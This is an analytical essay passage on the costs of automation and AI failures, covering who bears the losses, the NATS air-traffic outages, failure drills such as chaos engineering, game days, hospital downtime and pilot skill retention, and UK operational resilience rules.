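For society as a whole, it doesn't matter who bears the loss, so the test is:

G > p × L

If more automation makes staff worse at recovering from failures, the lumberjack effect appears in this model as a larger L. Automation can still pass both tests if failures are rare enough.

Suppose an invoice office would save £300,000 a year by automating. One year in ten, a failure would cause an extra £4 million of losses, three quarters of them to suppliers who are paid late. The losses would average £400,000 a year, so society would be £100,000 a year worse off. But the office would bear only £100,000 of the average annual loss and still gain £200,000 a year overall, so it would automate.

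A social cost-benefit test must also count the gains to people outside the organization. If faster payment in ordinary years is worth more than £100,000 a year to the suppliers, the automation is worthwhile after all.

Automation can reduce the average annual loss while making the worst single loss larger. Suppose an office has an outage every two years that costs £200,000, and new software would replace these with one every 20 years that costs £1.5 million. The average loss falls from £100,000 to £75,000 a year, but the worst single loss is seven and a half times as large. An office with £1 million in reserve could survive the old outages but not one of the larger ones, and there is a 40 percent chance of at least one larger outage in the first ten years with the new software.

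Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value. A cautious owner might reject any option that could bankrupt the firm. A company with a hundred such offices can rely more on expected value, because it can absorb one office's bad year as long as the offices don't all fail together.

### The price of 200 extra staff

When NATS's flight planning software failed in August 2023, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand. This is a rare case with published figures for most of the model's terms. NATS had already automated, so the question was whether to pay for more fallback capacity. Extra staff are worthwhile for NATS if they cost less than the probability of a failure, times the loss they would prevent, times NATS's share of that loss.

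The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) published these estimates in its independent review:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| About 200 extra staff, to match 80 percent of the software's capacity in the busiest seven months | £10.75 million a year |
| Cost of the failure to airlines | About £65 million |
| Total cost of the failure | £75 million to £100 million |
| Penalty for NATS | About £1.8 million |

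The penalty came entirely from that one day, since NATS would otherwise have met its targets for 2023. It was about 2 percent of the total cost, though NATS also had to pay for repairs.

On the generous assumption that the extra staff would have prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves for society if a similar failure happened at least once every seven to nine years (£75 million or £100 million divided by £10.75 million a year). NATS itself would break even only if there were about six such failures a year.

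Even six failures a year might not make hiring the staff profitable, because the regulator capped the penalty for delays at 1.25 percent of NATS's "determined costs," the main basis for the revenue NATS may collect. Unless those costs exceeded £860 million a year, the staff would cost more than the largest possible penalty, and hiring them would be unprofitable however many failures occurred.

The frequency of such failures is hard to estimate. Gulf Times lists technical failures at NATS in 2013, 2014, 2019 and 2023, and two more followed in July 2025 and September 2026, which is about one every two years. Counting all six would overstate the value of keeping staff to type in flight plans, because the failures affected several different systems, including the telephones, and these staff would have helped with few of them. In 2026, for example, the fault corrupted data in the system they would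 have typed the plans into.

The flight planning software has had one known failure on this scale since NATS installed it in 2018. One failure in eight years is close to the break-even rate for society, but a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. By a standard statistical calculation, the average could be anything from one failure every year and a half to one every three centuries. NATS has fixed the fault, which should make another failure less likely.

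The size of the loss is uncertain too. Ryanair first estimated its costs at £15 million and later lowered the estimate to £4.6 million. The panel could not calculate what passengers lost through missed holidays and unpaid days off work.

The panel rejected a full or substantial manual substitute for the software for reasons of both safety and cost. Manual entry carries a risk of typing errors, and NATS pointed out that airlines change their plans more often during a disruption, which adds work when there is less capacity to handle it.

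Another option was to keep specialist engineers on site at all times, instead of on call at home. NATS calculated that this would take 102 more engineers and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. In August 2023, having a specialist on site would have saved a journey of about an hour and a half. NATS also doubted that the extra engineers could stay expert, because its specialists learn mainly by working on new projects. The panel proposed a cheaper compromise of keeping specialists on site during the busy summer months.

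### Stronger incentives and another failure

The panel rejected full manual fallback but urged the CAA to strengthen NATS's financial incentives to provide a resilient service. These positions are consistent because a company that bears more of the loss has more reason to look for the cheapest way to prevent it, which may not involve hiring anyone. Suppose a software change would prevent a £50 million loss once every ten years. It would be worth £5 million a year to society, but only £100,000 a year to a company that bears 2 percent of the loss.

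Other industries place a larger share of the cost of a failure on the company responsible. The panel said the owners of cables that connect offshore wind farms to the grid can lose up to half a year's revenue after a long outage, with the loss spread over five years. Network Rail, which runs the railway track, compensates train companies for the refunds they give passengers when it is at fault.

But the panel did not want NATS to face unlimited liability. One large failure could cost far more than was reasonable for a company with NATS's revenues, and NATS would probably raise its charges every year to cover the risk. NATS itself objected that large liabilities could discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed, because the law, the licence and NATS's own culture already put safety first.

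Progress on incentives has been slow. The CAA's *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL’s August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025) deferred the issue to the next review of NATS's charges, with a final decision in 2028. (NERL is the NATS company licensed to run the service.) The CAA's *Addendum* (June 2026) reported that all 34 of the panel's recommendations were complete or part of continuing work, including a review of NATS's contingency arrangements.

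Less than three months later, on 8 September 2026, NATS's core flight data system failed. According to NATS (2026), controllers used practised fallback procedures and coordinated aircraft handovers by hand, and NATS handled about 1,800 fewer flights than forecast. Muncaster (2026), in *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*, reports a Cyber Monitoring Centre estimate of up to £76 million in costs when overseas airlines are included. Organizations other than NATS bore almost all of these costs.

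The recommendations may still have been useful, since a different system failed and the disruption might have been worse without them. The CAA is reviewing the failure and is due to publish its final report by 8 March 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Guardian Reports NATS Chief Joked About Unpopularity as CAA Reviews September Outage* (2026).

The rules about who pays had not changed much either. The CAA (2026) expected the failure to count as "extraordinary circumstances," which means that airlines must look after stranded passengers but probably don't owe them compensation. In Airlines UK's *UK airlines comment & letter to Transport Secretary* (2026), the industry group complained that airlines absorb the costs of failures they did not cause. Airlines also have no recourse to NATS for these costs, according to OAG's *Who Pays the Price of the Latest Air Traffic Control Failure?*

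Travel insurance covers some of the remaining costs. Policies commonly start to pay after a delay of two or four hours but generally exclude anything airlines must pay by law, according to Insurance Business' *NATS glitch cancels more than 1,300 UK flights as insurers assess claims* (2026). These arrangements determine whether an airline, an insurer or a passenger pays, but they do little to make NATS prevent the next failure.

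### Firms that cannot pay for the worst case

A firm that is legally liable for all the harm it causes may still not pay for all of it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. They have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own.

Suppose a payroll company has assets of £2 million and a 2 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost its clients £10 million. Fallback staff at £100,000 a year would prevent the loss. They are worth paying for, since the clients' average loss is £200,000 a year. But the company can lose at most £2 million, or £40,000 a year on average, so it saves money by not hiring them.

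The company's share of the loss shrinks as the loss grows. It would bear half of a £4 million loss but only 2 percent of a £100 million one. Limited liability therefore does most to weaken precautions against the most severe breakdowns.

A law that makes companies buy insurance when they automate whole functions can help if insurers inspect each company's fallback arrangements and charge more when they are poor. If every company pays the same premium, a company doesn't lower its premium by keeping staff who can take over when the automation fails.

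### Cheaper rivals and quiet years

Competition can put pressure on careful firms too. If the payroll company has 500 clients, the fallback staff add £200 a year to each client's bill. Clients can easily compare prices but can rarely see how well a supplier would recover from a failure. A rival that saves the £200 has a 90 percent chance of going five years without a failure, and by then it may have taken many of the clients.

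Kulveit and colleagues expect similar competitive pressure on firms that keep people closely involved in overseeing AI. But clients can counter this pressure by asking for evidence of past recoveries or writing penalties into contracts. Competition also can't explain NATS's choices, because it has a monopoly on managing en route flights over the UK.

Managers may also misjudge the probability of a failure. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig and colleagues (2004) had people choose between gambles after either reading the odds or sampling the outcomes. People who read the odds tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. The researchers explored two possible reasons for the choices of people who sampled: small samples often miss rare outcomes, and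 people give extra weight to the most recent outcomes they saw.

A manager usually learns about outages by living through them, and so sees only a sample of them. If a failure happens once every 20 years on average, a manager five years into the job has a 77 percent chance of never having seen one.

A few years without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare. If failures happen at a steady average rate of r a year, the probability of none in n years is e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r × n is about 3. So after n years without a failure, one can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below 3/n a year. For NATS's extra staff, the break-even point for society was one failure every seven to nine years. Being 95 percent confident that failures were rarer than that would take between 21 and 28 years without a failure or a major change to the software.

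Managers don't need to be 95 percent sure to make a sensible choice. But after three or four years without a severe breakdown, they should still rely more on the records of similar systems elsewhere than on their own experience.

### When many firms use one AI supplier

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 percent chance of a severe AI failure every year, and each failure costs the firm £1 million. The average total loss is £1 million a year, whether the firms use separate systems or the same one. If the systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all the firms use one supplier and fail together, they have a 1 percent chance each year of losing £100 million at once.

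The loss per firm would probably also be higher if many firms failed at once. When one firm fails, its customers can go to a competitor, and the firm can hire temporary staff or consultants. The accounting firm AccComp could turn to its old vendor's consultants to find the missing entries in its books. If a hundred firms need the same consultants on the same day, most will have to wait. A firm that chooses the most popular supplier has little reason to consider the delay it would add for other firms.

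Buying from two vendors may not solve the problem, because both may rely on the same AI model or data centre. Muncaster reports that after the 2026 air traffic failure, Ciaran Martin, chair of the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee, advised organizations to plan for risks in "systems they depend on, not just the systems they own."

A shared supplier can still be the better choice. A large one can afford more engineers, and it can fix a fault for all its clients at once. If it fails a fifth as often as the separate systems would, the 100 firms' average loss falls to £200,000 a year, assuming each firm still loses £1 million per failure. The average loss is again lower and the worst case larger, but the worst case now hits a whole industry, and no single firm has reason to plan for that.

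### When reliability raises the loss

So far, we have treated the loss from a failure as fixed. But if skills fade without use, staff will be worse at recovering from a failure after ten years without one than after a single year. More reliable software could then increase the loss from each failure.

Suppose an outage costs £100,000 if the staff are in practice and £1 million if they have lost the skill completely. Without practice, half of their remaining advantage disappears every two years. After t years without an outage, the next one costs:

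loss = £1,000,000 − £900,000 × 0.5^(t/2)

If outages come at regular intervals, and each one brings the staff fully back into practice, the costs are:

| Years between outages | Loss per outage | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £364,000 | £364,000 |
| 2 | £550,000 | £275,000 |
| 5 | £841,000 | £168,000 |
| 10 | £972,000 | £97,000 |
| 20 | £999,000 | £50,000 |

Each outage costs more as the software becomes more reliable, but the average loss per year keeps falling. Greater reliability raises the average yearly loss only if the loss per outage grows faster than the time between outages. For example, if the time between outages doubles, the loss per outage must more than double.

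Forgetting alone may not have such a large effect, because staff can't become worse than completely unskilled, but losing people might. If the only clerk who understands the customs rules retires in the eighth year, an outage in the tenth might cost £3 million. That would average £300,000 a year, which is worse than an outage every two years.

The rate of forgetting in this example is invented, and few firms know their own. But the example shows that a firm would need to find out whether its losses level off after several years without a breakdown or jump when somebody leaves.

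Gan and Gan's recent economic model of AI shows when managers who foresee a loss of skill should accept it, but it does not show whether real managers calculate this correctly.

Two other models include effects beyond the single firm. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, argues that automating entry-level work raises productivity immediately but can slow later growth, because fewer beginners learn from experts. A rough calculation in the paper suggests this could lower annual US growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of having people verify it. Firms then profit from using AI output that nobody has properly checked, while others bear some of the risk.

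A firm also bears only part of the loss when it doesn't train beginners. It would have to pay for the training, but a competitor might later hire the people it trained. If every firm leaves training to others, none will find experts to hire after an outage. These models are theoretical and don't measure how often AI systems fail or how much recovery costs.

### Protection that costs less than people

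A firm can accept rare breakdowns without being careless. If outages cost an average of £75,000 a year and the staff who could prevent them would cost £200,000, hiring those staff wastes money, even if the firm bears the whole loss from the outages. Spending the same £200,000 on catching everyday errors might prevent more harm.

The firm may still want protection against bankruptcy, and insurance could provide it for half the cost of the staff. An insurer might charge £100,000 a year to cover the £75,000 average loss, its own costs and a profit. But insurance pays only after the event, and it can't process invoices in the meantime. An insurer may also limit its cover if one AI supplier's failure could bring claims from thousands of clients at once.

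Backup systems can also be cheaper than people, provided they don't run the same faulty program as the main system, which NATS's backup did in 2023. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's panel, NATS uses different software in its backups for radio and radar. For flight plans, NATS considered the cost of developing, integrating and testing a second program too high. Neither NATS nor the manufacturer knew of any air traffic service that used different software in its flight-plan backup.

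Changing how software fails may cost even less. After the 2023 failure, NATS engineers added filters to stop the same kind of flight plan from shutting the system down again. The panel thought the original design should have been better at setting such a plan aside. NATS defended the shutdown, saying the software couldn't determine whether the problem affected one plan or many. An invoice office can more safely set aside a doubtful invoice and process the rest, because it can check the held invoice the next day.

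Where the backup must be people, they can do other jobs between failures. If 200 such employees each practised the manual work for two days a year, the practice would take 400 working days, or about two full-time jobs. They would also need more terminals than NATS had in 2023, and enough of them would have to be available on a public holiday.

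## Failure drills, game days and chaos engineering

Practice costs less than spare staff, but it helps only if it prepares people for the failures they will face. Some software companies test whether it does by causing failures on purpose. In chaos engineering, engineers introduce a fault to see whether a service keeps working. On a game day, staff must also respond to a staged failure.

### Breaking software on purpose

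Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017), in *Chaos Engineering*, describe how Netflix runs these experiments:

1. Engineers choose a measure of normal output. Netflix counts how many people start a video each second, which rises and falls predictably over the day.
2. They predict that this number will hold steady despite a particular fault.
3. They cause the fault for a small group of users and leave a similar group alone.
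4. They compare the two groups. If fewer people in the first group start a video, the engineers have found a weakness to repair.

For example, one Netflix service stores the point where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, videos should start from the beginning. Engineers could make it fail for a small percentage of users and check that those users start as many videos as everyone else. Engineers also monitor more detailed measurements, such as delays inside the system, and may end an experiment early if these look wrong. *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, a short statement of the method, makes engineers responsible for keeping any harm to customers small.

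Netflix repeats its experiments because engineers change its software hundreds of times a day, so old results soon go out of date. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen machines every weekday. Once a month, engineers simulate the failure of a whole Amazon region and redirect its users elsewhere. Repeated tests might have revealed that a check had disappeared from NATS's flight planning software in 2021, but only if someone had thought to include a flight plan like the one that later stopped the software.

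Netflix experiments on its live service because no test copy behaves exactly like the real one. Other firms may be more cautious. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources that covered live experiments, although running them is one of the main principles of chaos engineering.

Basiri and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, call Chaos Monkey a success because engineers there now routinely design services to survive the loss of a machine. They don't report how much this change in practice reduced outages.

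When a chaos experiment goes well, the software handles the failure and engineers don't have to intervene. Chaos Monkey runs only in working hours so that engineers can step in, but they get less practice as the software improves, which is the problem Bainbridge warned about. A firm that relies on chaos engineering alone could make its software more robust while its staff become less able to handle failures.

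### Google's staged disasters

Google's game days involve hundreds of people over several days each year. The programme began in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, Google's own account, reports that the organizers keep some experts and leaders out of the exercise so that everyone else has to manage without them.

One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters. The organizers shut down a data center, and some teams moved their services to their office workstations. This didn't work because the organizers had disconnected the offices too. The shutdown also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their computers. Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at once and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

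Several of the problems that Google discovered had little to do with software:

- Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency calls, but redirecting the alerts required a system that the "earthquake" had disabled.
- A data center needed diesel for its generators. Its staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-digit bill on a personal credit card.
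- Only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40.

These drills have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. To limit the damage, a central team watches every test and can reverse it. A service can skip a test it would certainly fail, since there is little to learn from an outage that everyone expects, but it cannot skip one just because its owners are sure it would pass.

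### The failure Facebook had not rehearsed

Facebook's services went down for about six hours on 4 October 2021 (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*). According to Facebook (2021), the outage began during routine maintenance, when a command meant to assess the capacity of its main network disconnected all its data centers. An auditing tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

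Facebook's smaller facilities, which provide the addresses other computers need to reach it, are programmed to withdraw from service when they lose contact with the data centers. All of them withdrew at once. Engineers could not connect remotely, even through the separate emergency network, and many of their tools for investigating outages had stopped working. Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where security measures against intruders slowed them down.

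Facebook had long run "storm" drills in which it took a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of the entire network. The drills still helped with the restart. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes or damaged equipment. Engineers had practised increasing the load gradually, and they brought the services back without another system-wide failure.

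Facebook believes the drills helped, but nobody can rerun the outage without them to check. Its view is plausible because a careful restart is much the same job whatever caused the outage. Firms should therefore practise the tasks that many failures have in common, such as finding half-finished work, deciding what is urgent and restarting safely.

Google has also found that real disasters differ from imagined ones. Network Computing quotes Google's Krishnan as saying that Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions."

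### Training with automation that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, tested whether people handle automation failures better after experiencing some in training. They ran 24 engineering students through a version of the space-capsule simulation and later excluded one of them. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended what to do.

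The researchers warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of them. For the other half it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they knew. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, later missed another, and finally gave a wrong diagnosis.

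| What the aid did | Students who had only been warned | Students who had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
| Missed a second fault | 22% failed to notice in time | 18% failed to notice in time |
| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

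The warning alone did little, while experiencing missed faults helped a great deal. Students who had only been warned caught up after one real miss, but in a firm that first miss could be expensive.

The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern. Students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely between alarms. Staff who practise for a crash may therefore be no better at spotting a wrong payment. Checking isn't always enough either, since a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at all the readings they needed to reject it.

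The training and the test took place on the same day, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last until an outage two years later. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even among experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Practice with automation that fails may work better than simple practice, but the evidence from Bahner and colleagues covers only one kind of failure.

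### What airline pilots remember

Skills learned long ago are a separate problem. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. During the arrival phase, without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to steer, they strayed substantially from 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the automation on, the figures were 0, 4 and 1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots said they practised flying this way at least sometimes.

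The pilots had much more trouble navigating by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route. None of them practised this. All but one could still tune the equipment, but only one completed the arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after the aborted landing. Most of the serious errors happened because pilots lost track of where they were and what to do next.

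A claims clerk might have the same difficulty after years of automation. The clerk could still fill in a payment form quickly but forget which claims were waiting for a medical report. To practise keeping track of claims, staff need to handle them from start to finish.

When their airspeed readings were wrong, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of them set it off at least four times. Seven of the 16 had practised dealing with puzzling readings at least sometimes in airline training, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. But with so few pilots, the study could have missed a real benefit from the training.

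Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. Casner and colleagues cite stronger evidence of forgetting from a 1971 experiment, in which pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but they became significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

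### Hospitals without their computers

Hospital staff who go back to paper when the records system fails are in much the same position as office workers. *What Goes Up, Must Come Down* (Lyon, Jones and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of three years of US incident reports. In nearly half the incidents, hospitals had no procedure for such failures or did not follow it.

Lyon and colleagues describe drills at four hospitals in Sydney. At least every six months, trainers run a drill in at least three randomly chosen units, asking randomly chosen staff to find the emergency kit, log in to the backup computer and print a patient's medication record. Staff also check the backup computers every day. These checks showed that the backup program failed to update on some computer about once a week. The hospitals later used their procedure during a planned eight-hour shutdown, but judged its success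 mainly from staff feedback.

*Digital Twin–Based Virtual Hospital Platform for IT Outage Disaster Response Training* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a drill in which 60 staff at a South Korean hospital rehearsed a computer failure in a virtual copy of the hospital. They took all seven imaginary patients from registration to payment, in 25 to 47 minutes each, but the hospital has about 3,500 outpatient visits on a typical day. The drill showed that staff could follow the procedure, but it did not show whether they could keep up with the queue, which was the main difficulty at NATS. It also had no comparison group.

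*Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a real shutdown of about 90 minutes at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff issued 22 prescriptions through an emergency system, taking an average of 18 minutes and 40 seconds for each one. The hospital had announced the shutdown in advance and held it at two in the morning, so a surprise failure at midday would be much harder to handle.

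The clearest measured improvement comes from rehearsals for mass casualties rather than computer failures. In *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four Swiss pharmacies each took part in two exercises at least four months apart. They completed 69 percent of the expected actions in the first and 84 percent in the second, and the time to assemble a crisis team fell from 23 to 5 minutes. Three pharmacies wrote their first disaster plans between the exercises, so the plans may have helped as much as the practice. The study did not include pharmacies without drills for comparison.

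None of these studies compares real outages at hospitals that had held drills with outages at hospitals that had not. The evidence from real outages is mostly testimony. Penn Medicine describes a nurse manager who had been through a hospital-wide exercise within the past year. When the records system failed, the manager immediately set out the paper forms and helped colleagues, most of whom had never used them. Other reports measure opinions. *EHR Training With Escape Rooms For New Nurses Shows Results* (Fox, 2025) reports that new nurses felt more confident after training in a simulated escape room, but confident nurses may still make mistakes.

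Requiring drills does not ensure that they happen. ANIA's *Optimizing Nursing Performance during Electronic Health Record Downtime* describes a US clinic whose policies required a drill every quarter. In the third quarter of 2023, only 18 percent of departments held one. The accountants at AccComp similarly neglected optional training.

### AI agents that run the experiments

*ChaosEater* (2025) describes a system in which AI agents use language models to automate chaos experiments from start to finish. One agent chooses measurable signs of normal operation, such as the error rate, starting with the part of the tested system most likely to have problems. Users can set limits, such as requiring an experiment to finish within a minute.

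Agents make it easier to run failure tests often, but engineers who leave the testing to them get less practice at working out how their own systems could fail. These tests also check only whether the software survives a fault. A firm whose agents run a whole function also needs to know whether its people could take over from the agents.

### A drill programme for a claims office

Suppose AI agents decide 1,000 insurance claims a day. The office has 20 people who can do the work by hand, though they normally deal with complaints and complicated cases. Each needs half an hour per claim, so each can decide 15 in a 7.5-hour day. If they are in practice, together they could handle 300 claims a day, or 30 percent of the normal load.

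The office could combine four kinds of drill. The figures are assumptions, and an office would need to replace them with its own.

| Drill | Staff days a year | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual days: each person works without AI one day a quarter | 80 | Speed and accuracy by hand | How staff react to a surprise |
| Blind handling: staff decide 30 random claims a week without seeing the AI's answers | 114 | How often staff and the AI disagree | Errors that both make |
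| Planted errors: managers add 10 wrong decisions a month to those that reviewers check | 24 | The share of errors that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody planted |
| Timed shutdowns: the AI stops for half a day twice a year | 27 | Time to notice and start work, claims decided, and backlog | Longer or wider outages |

**Manual days** mainly keep staff in practice. Staff can process some claims by hand while the AI handles the rest as usual, so customers don't have to wait. Staff should work from the original documents and follow some claims to the end, because the pilots had the most difficulty keeping track.

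**Blind handling** gives staff regular practice and can also reveal slow drift in the AI's decisions. The 1,560 claims a year take staff 104 days. If staff and the AI disagree on one in ten, a senior colleague needs about ten more days to decide who is right. But blind handling won't reveal an error if staff apply the same wrong rule as the AI, as happened with Robodebt.

**Planted errors** are wrong claims decisions inserted to test the reviewers. Managers must remove them before the office pays anyone, and preparing and tracking each one takes about an hour and a half. The errors should vary, because the students who had learned to notice missed alarms still followed a wrong diagnosis. An AI agent could write the errors more cheaply, but if it uses the same model as the claims agents, it may leave out mistakes that the model doesn't recognize.

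Managers should not read too much into one month's score. If reviewers catch 7 of 10 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. If they catch 84 of 120 over a year, their true rate is probably between 61 and 78 percent.

Timed shutdowns come closest to a real outage. About 500 claims arrive in half a day, and the staff can decide at most 150 of them. If they need an hour to find the forms and divide up the work, they will decide only 110. Entering the decisions into the system afterwards takes someone about three working days per shutdown, at ten minutes a claim.

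Managers should stop the agents in the middle of their work, because a real failure can happen before they finish. One agent may have requested a doctor's report, and another may have promised a payment it has not made. Staff need to find these unfinished claims before they can decide them. The office can begin with one type of claim for an hour, and switch the AI back on if an urgent claim, such as one from a family that needs somewhere to stay after a fire, waits too long.

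The whole programme takes 245 working days a year, slightly more than one full-time job, and costs £73,500 at £300 a day. If a severe failure happens once every ten years, the drills must reduce the loss from each one by £735,000 to pay for themselves. A smaller reduction could be enough if blind handling and planted errors also help the office catch everyday mistakes.

Even a perfect record would not prove that the office is ready for a new kind of failure. Suppose it passes all eight shutdowns it holds in four years. An office that would fail 31 percent of such shutdowns still has about a 5 percent chance of passing eight in a row. The result also applies only to similar shutdowns. A real failure might lock staff out of their files, as Google's staged earthquake did, or happen on a public holiday, as the NATS failure did.

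The office can make its drills less predictable by asking an outsider to choose the date, the tools that will be unavailable and the experienced clerk who cannot take part. The outsider will think of some failures that the managers would not, but the drills can still include only failures that someone has imagined. Tests that regulators require have the same limit.

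## Operational resilience rules

Most firms can decide how well to prepare for a breakdown, and those that would bear only part of the loss may prepare too little. UK banks and insurers have less choice, because their regulators assume that disruptions will happen and require each firm to limit how long its most important services stay down.

The two main texts are *Building operational resilience* (2021), which contains the rules of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), and *Operational resilience* (2021), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

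### What UK firms must do

A firm first identifies its important business services, meaning client services whose disruption could cause intolerable harm or threaten the financial system. Harm is intolerable if clients can't easily recover from it, so inconvenience doesn't count. For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the maximum disruption it considers tolerable. The tolerance must include a length of time and may include other measures, such as the share of normal work completed.

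Next, the firm maps the people, processes, technology, facilities and information that the service depends on. It tests whether it could stay within its tolerance in a range of severe but plausible scenarios, and fixes the weaknesses it finds. Its board approves the results, and the firm keeps a written record that the FCA can ask to see.

The central duty is in rule 15A.2.9 of the FCA's handbook. A firm "must ensure it can remain within its impact tolerance" for all of these services, even during "a severe but plausible disruption to its operations." The rules took effect in March 2022, but firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet this duty.

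The PRA tells firms to ignore the cause and probability of a disruption when they set a tolerance. An insurer therefore can't use its software's five years without an outage to justify tolerating a longer one. But probability still matters in testing, because the duty covers only plausible disruptions. A manager who has never seen an AI supplier fail for a week may consider that implausible. The PRA suggests also basing scenarios on incidents in other firms, industries and countries, which should help correct this.

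### An insurer with one AI supplier

One of the FCA's fictional examples is a firm that handles motor insurance claims. It sets a tolerance of two days for its website and contact centre, because customers may need a courtesy car soon after an accident. In a test, a subcontractor abroad can't restore the contact centre's systems in time, and the firm has too few call handlers for the backlog. It responds by supervising its supplier more closely and planning to bring in and train extra call handlers straight after an outage.

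That plan might not work for an insurer whose AI agents decide claims. A new call handler may be useful within days, but learning to decide claims takes longer.

In the claims office from the drill programme, AI agents decide 1,000 claims a day, and 20 employees could decide 300 by hand. Suppose one supplier provides all the agents, and 100 of each day's claims are urgent.

| Step | What the insurer might do |
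|---|---|
| Identify the service | List "deciding home insurance claims" as an important business service |
| Set a tolerance | Allow no urgent claim to wait more than two days |
| Map what it depends on | Trace the agents back to the supplier, its AI model and its cloud provider, and name the 20 employees |
| Test | Assume that the agents stop for ten days while half of the 20 employees are away |
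| Fix weaknesses | Find a way to pick out urgent claims without the agents |

Ten employees can decide 150 claims a day, so the insurer could stay within this tolerance for all ten days. But 8,500 less urgent claims would be waiting at the end. The insurer would also need to know which claims were urgent, and the agents may have been doing that sorting.

The PRA expects firms to stay within their tolerances whether or not they use outside suppliers, so the insurer can't blame its supplier if it fails to do so. If a supplier won't provide enough information to show that the firm can stay within its tolerances, the FCA expects the firm to review the arrangement and change it if necessary.

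### People or a second system

The rules require a result, and the FCA's examples include both human and technical ways to achieve it. The motor claims firm plans for extra staff, while a payments firm adds a website as an alternative to its app and looks for other cloud providers. The insurer therefore doesn't have to keep people who can decide claims. It could pay a second AI supplier to take over in an emergency and let its employees lose their skills.

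The second system would have to keep working when the first one fails. The FCA warns firms not to assume that a substitute will survive a disruption if it relies on the same systems, processes or people. Agents from two suppliers may use the same AI model or cloud provider, and neither could decide claims correctly from corrupted policy records. The scenarios that the FCA tells firms to consider include data corruption and the unavailability of key people, so relying on a few experienced clerks is risky too.

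Mapping could reveal that a firm is running short of experts, since the FCA's guidance mentions team size, training, staff turnover and succession planning. But a firm maps what it needs to deliver the service, so once AI agents decide every claim, the map may include the engineers who maintain the agents but leave out people who could decide claims themselves.

The PRA accepts that some firms could not stay within tolerance if they lost power or telecommunications. A firm's board must judge whether failing in a particular scenario is acceptable and be able to explain why to supervisors. A supervisor could challenge an insurer that judged it acceptable to fail after losing its only AI supplier, but the rules set no minimum number of trained people.

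The Bank of England is considering stronger requirements for systems critical to the country's financial stability. Its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* raises the possibility of a "stand-in facility" that would deliver a minimum level of service. The facility too could be a second system and need not involve people who can do the work by hand.

### Services that keep running but decide wrongly

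The rules cover some wrong decisions. According to the PRA, a service that continues with "insufficient integrity" is outside its tolerance, and firms should test for this as well as for outages. The PRA also recognizes that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for example when a firm can't be sure its data are sound.

One of the FCA's examples is similar to a case of a wrong automated decision. An asset manager tests what would happen if an inaccurate order entered its systems in a volatile market. It finds that the losses would be large, partly because it has too few people to notice the error, and it improves its monitoring.

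It is less clear whether the rules cover a bad decision based on good data. In Robodebt, the software divided people's earnings correctly but applied an unlawful rule. An AI agent could also read an accurate policy record but misunderstand what the policy covers. A supervisor could reasonably treat that error as insufficient integrity, but the PRA's example concerns unreliable data.

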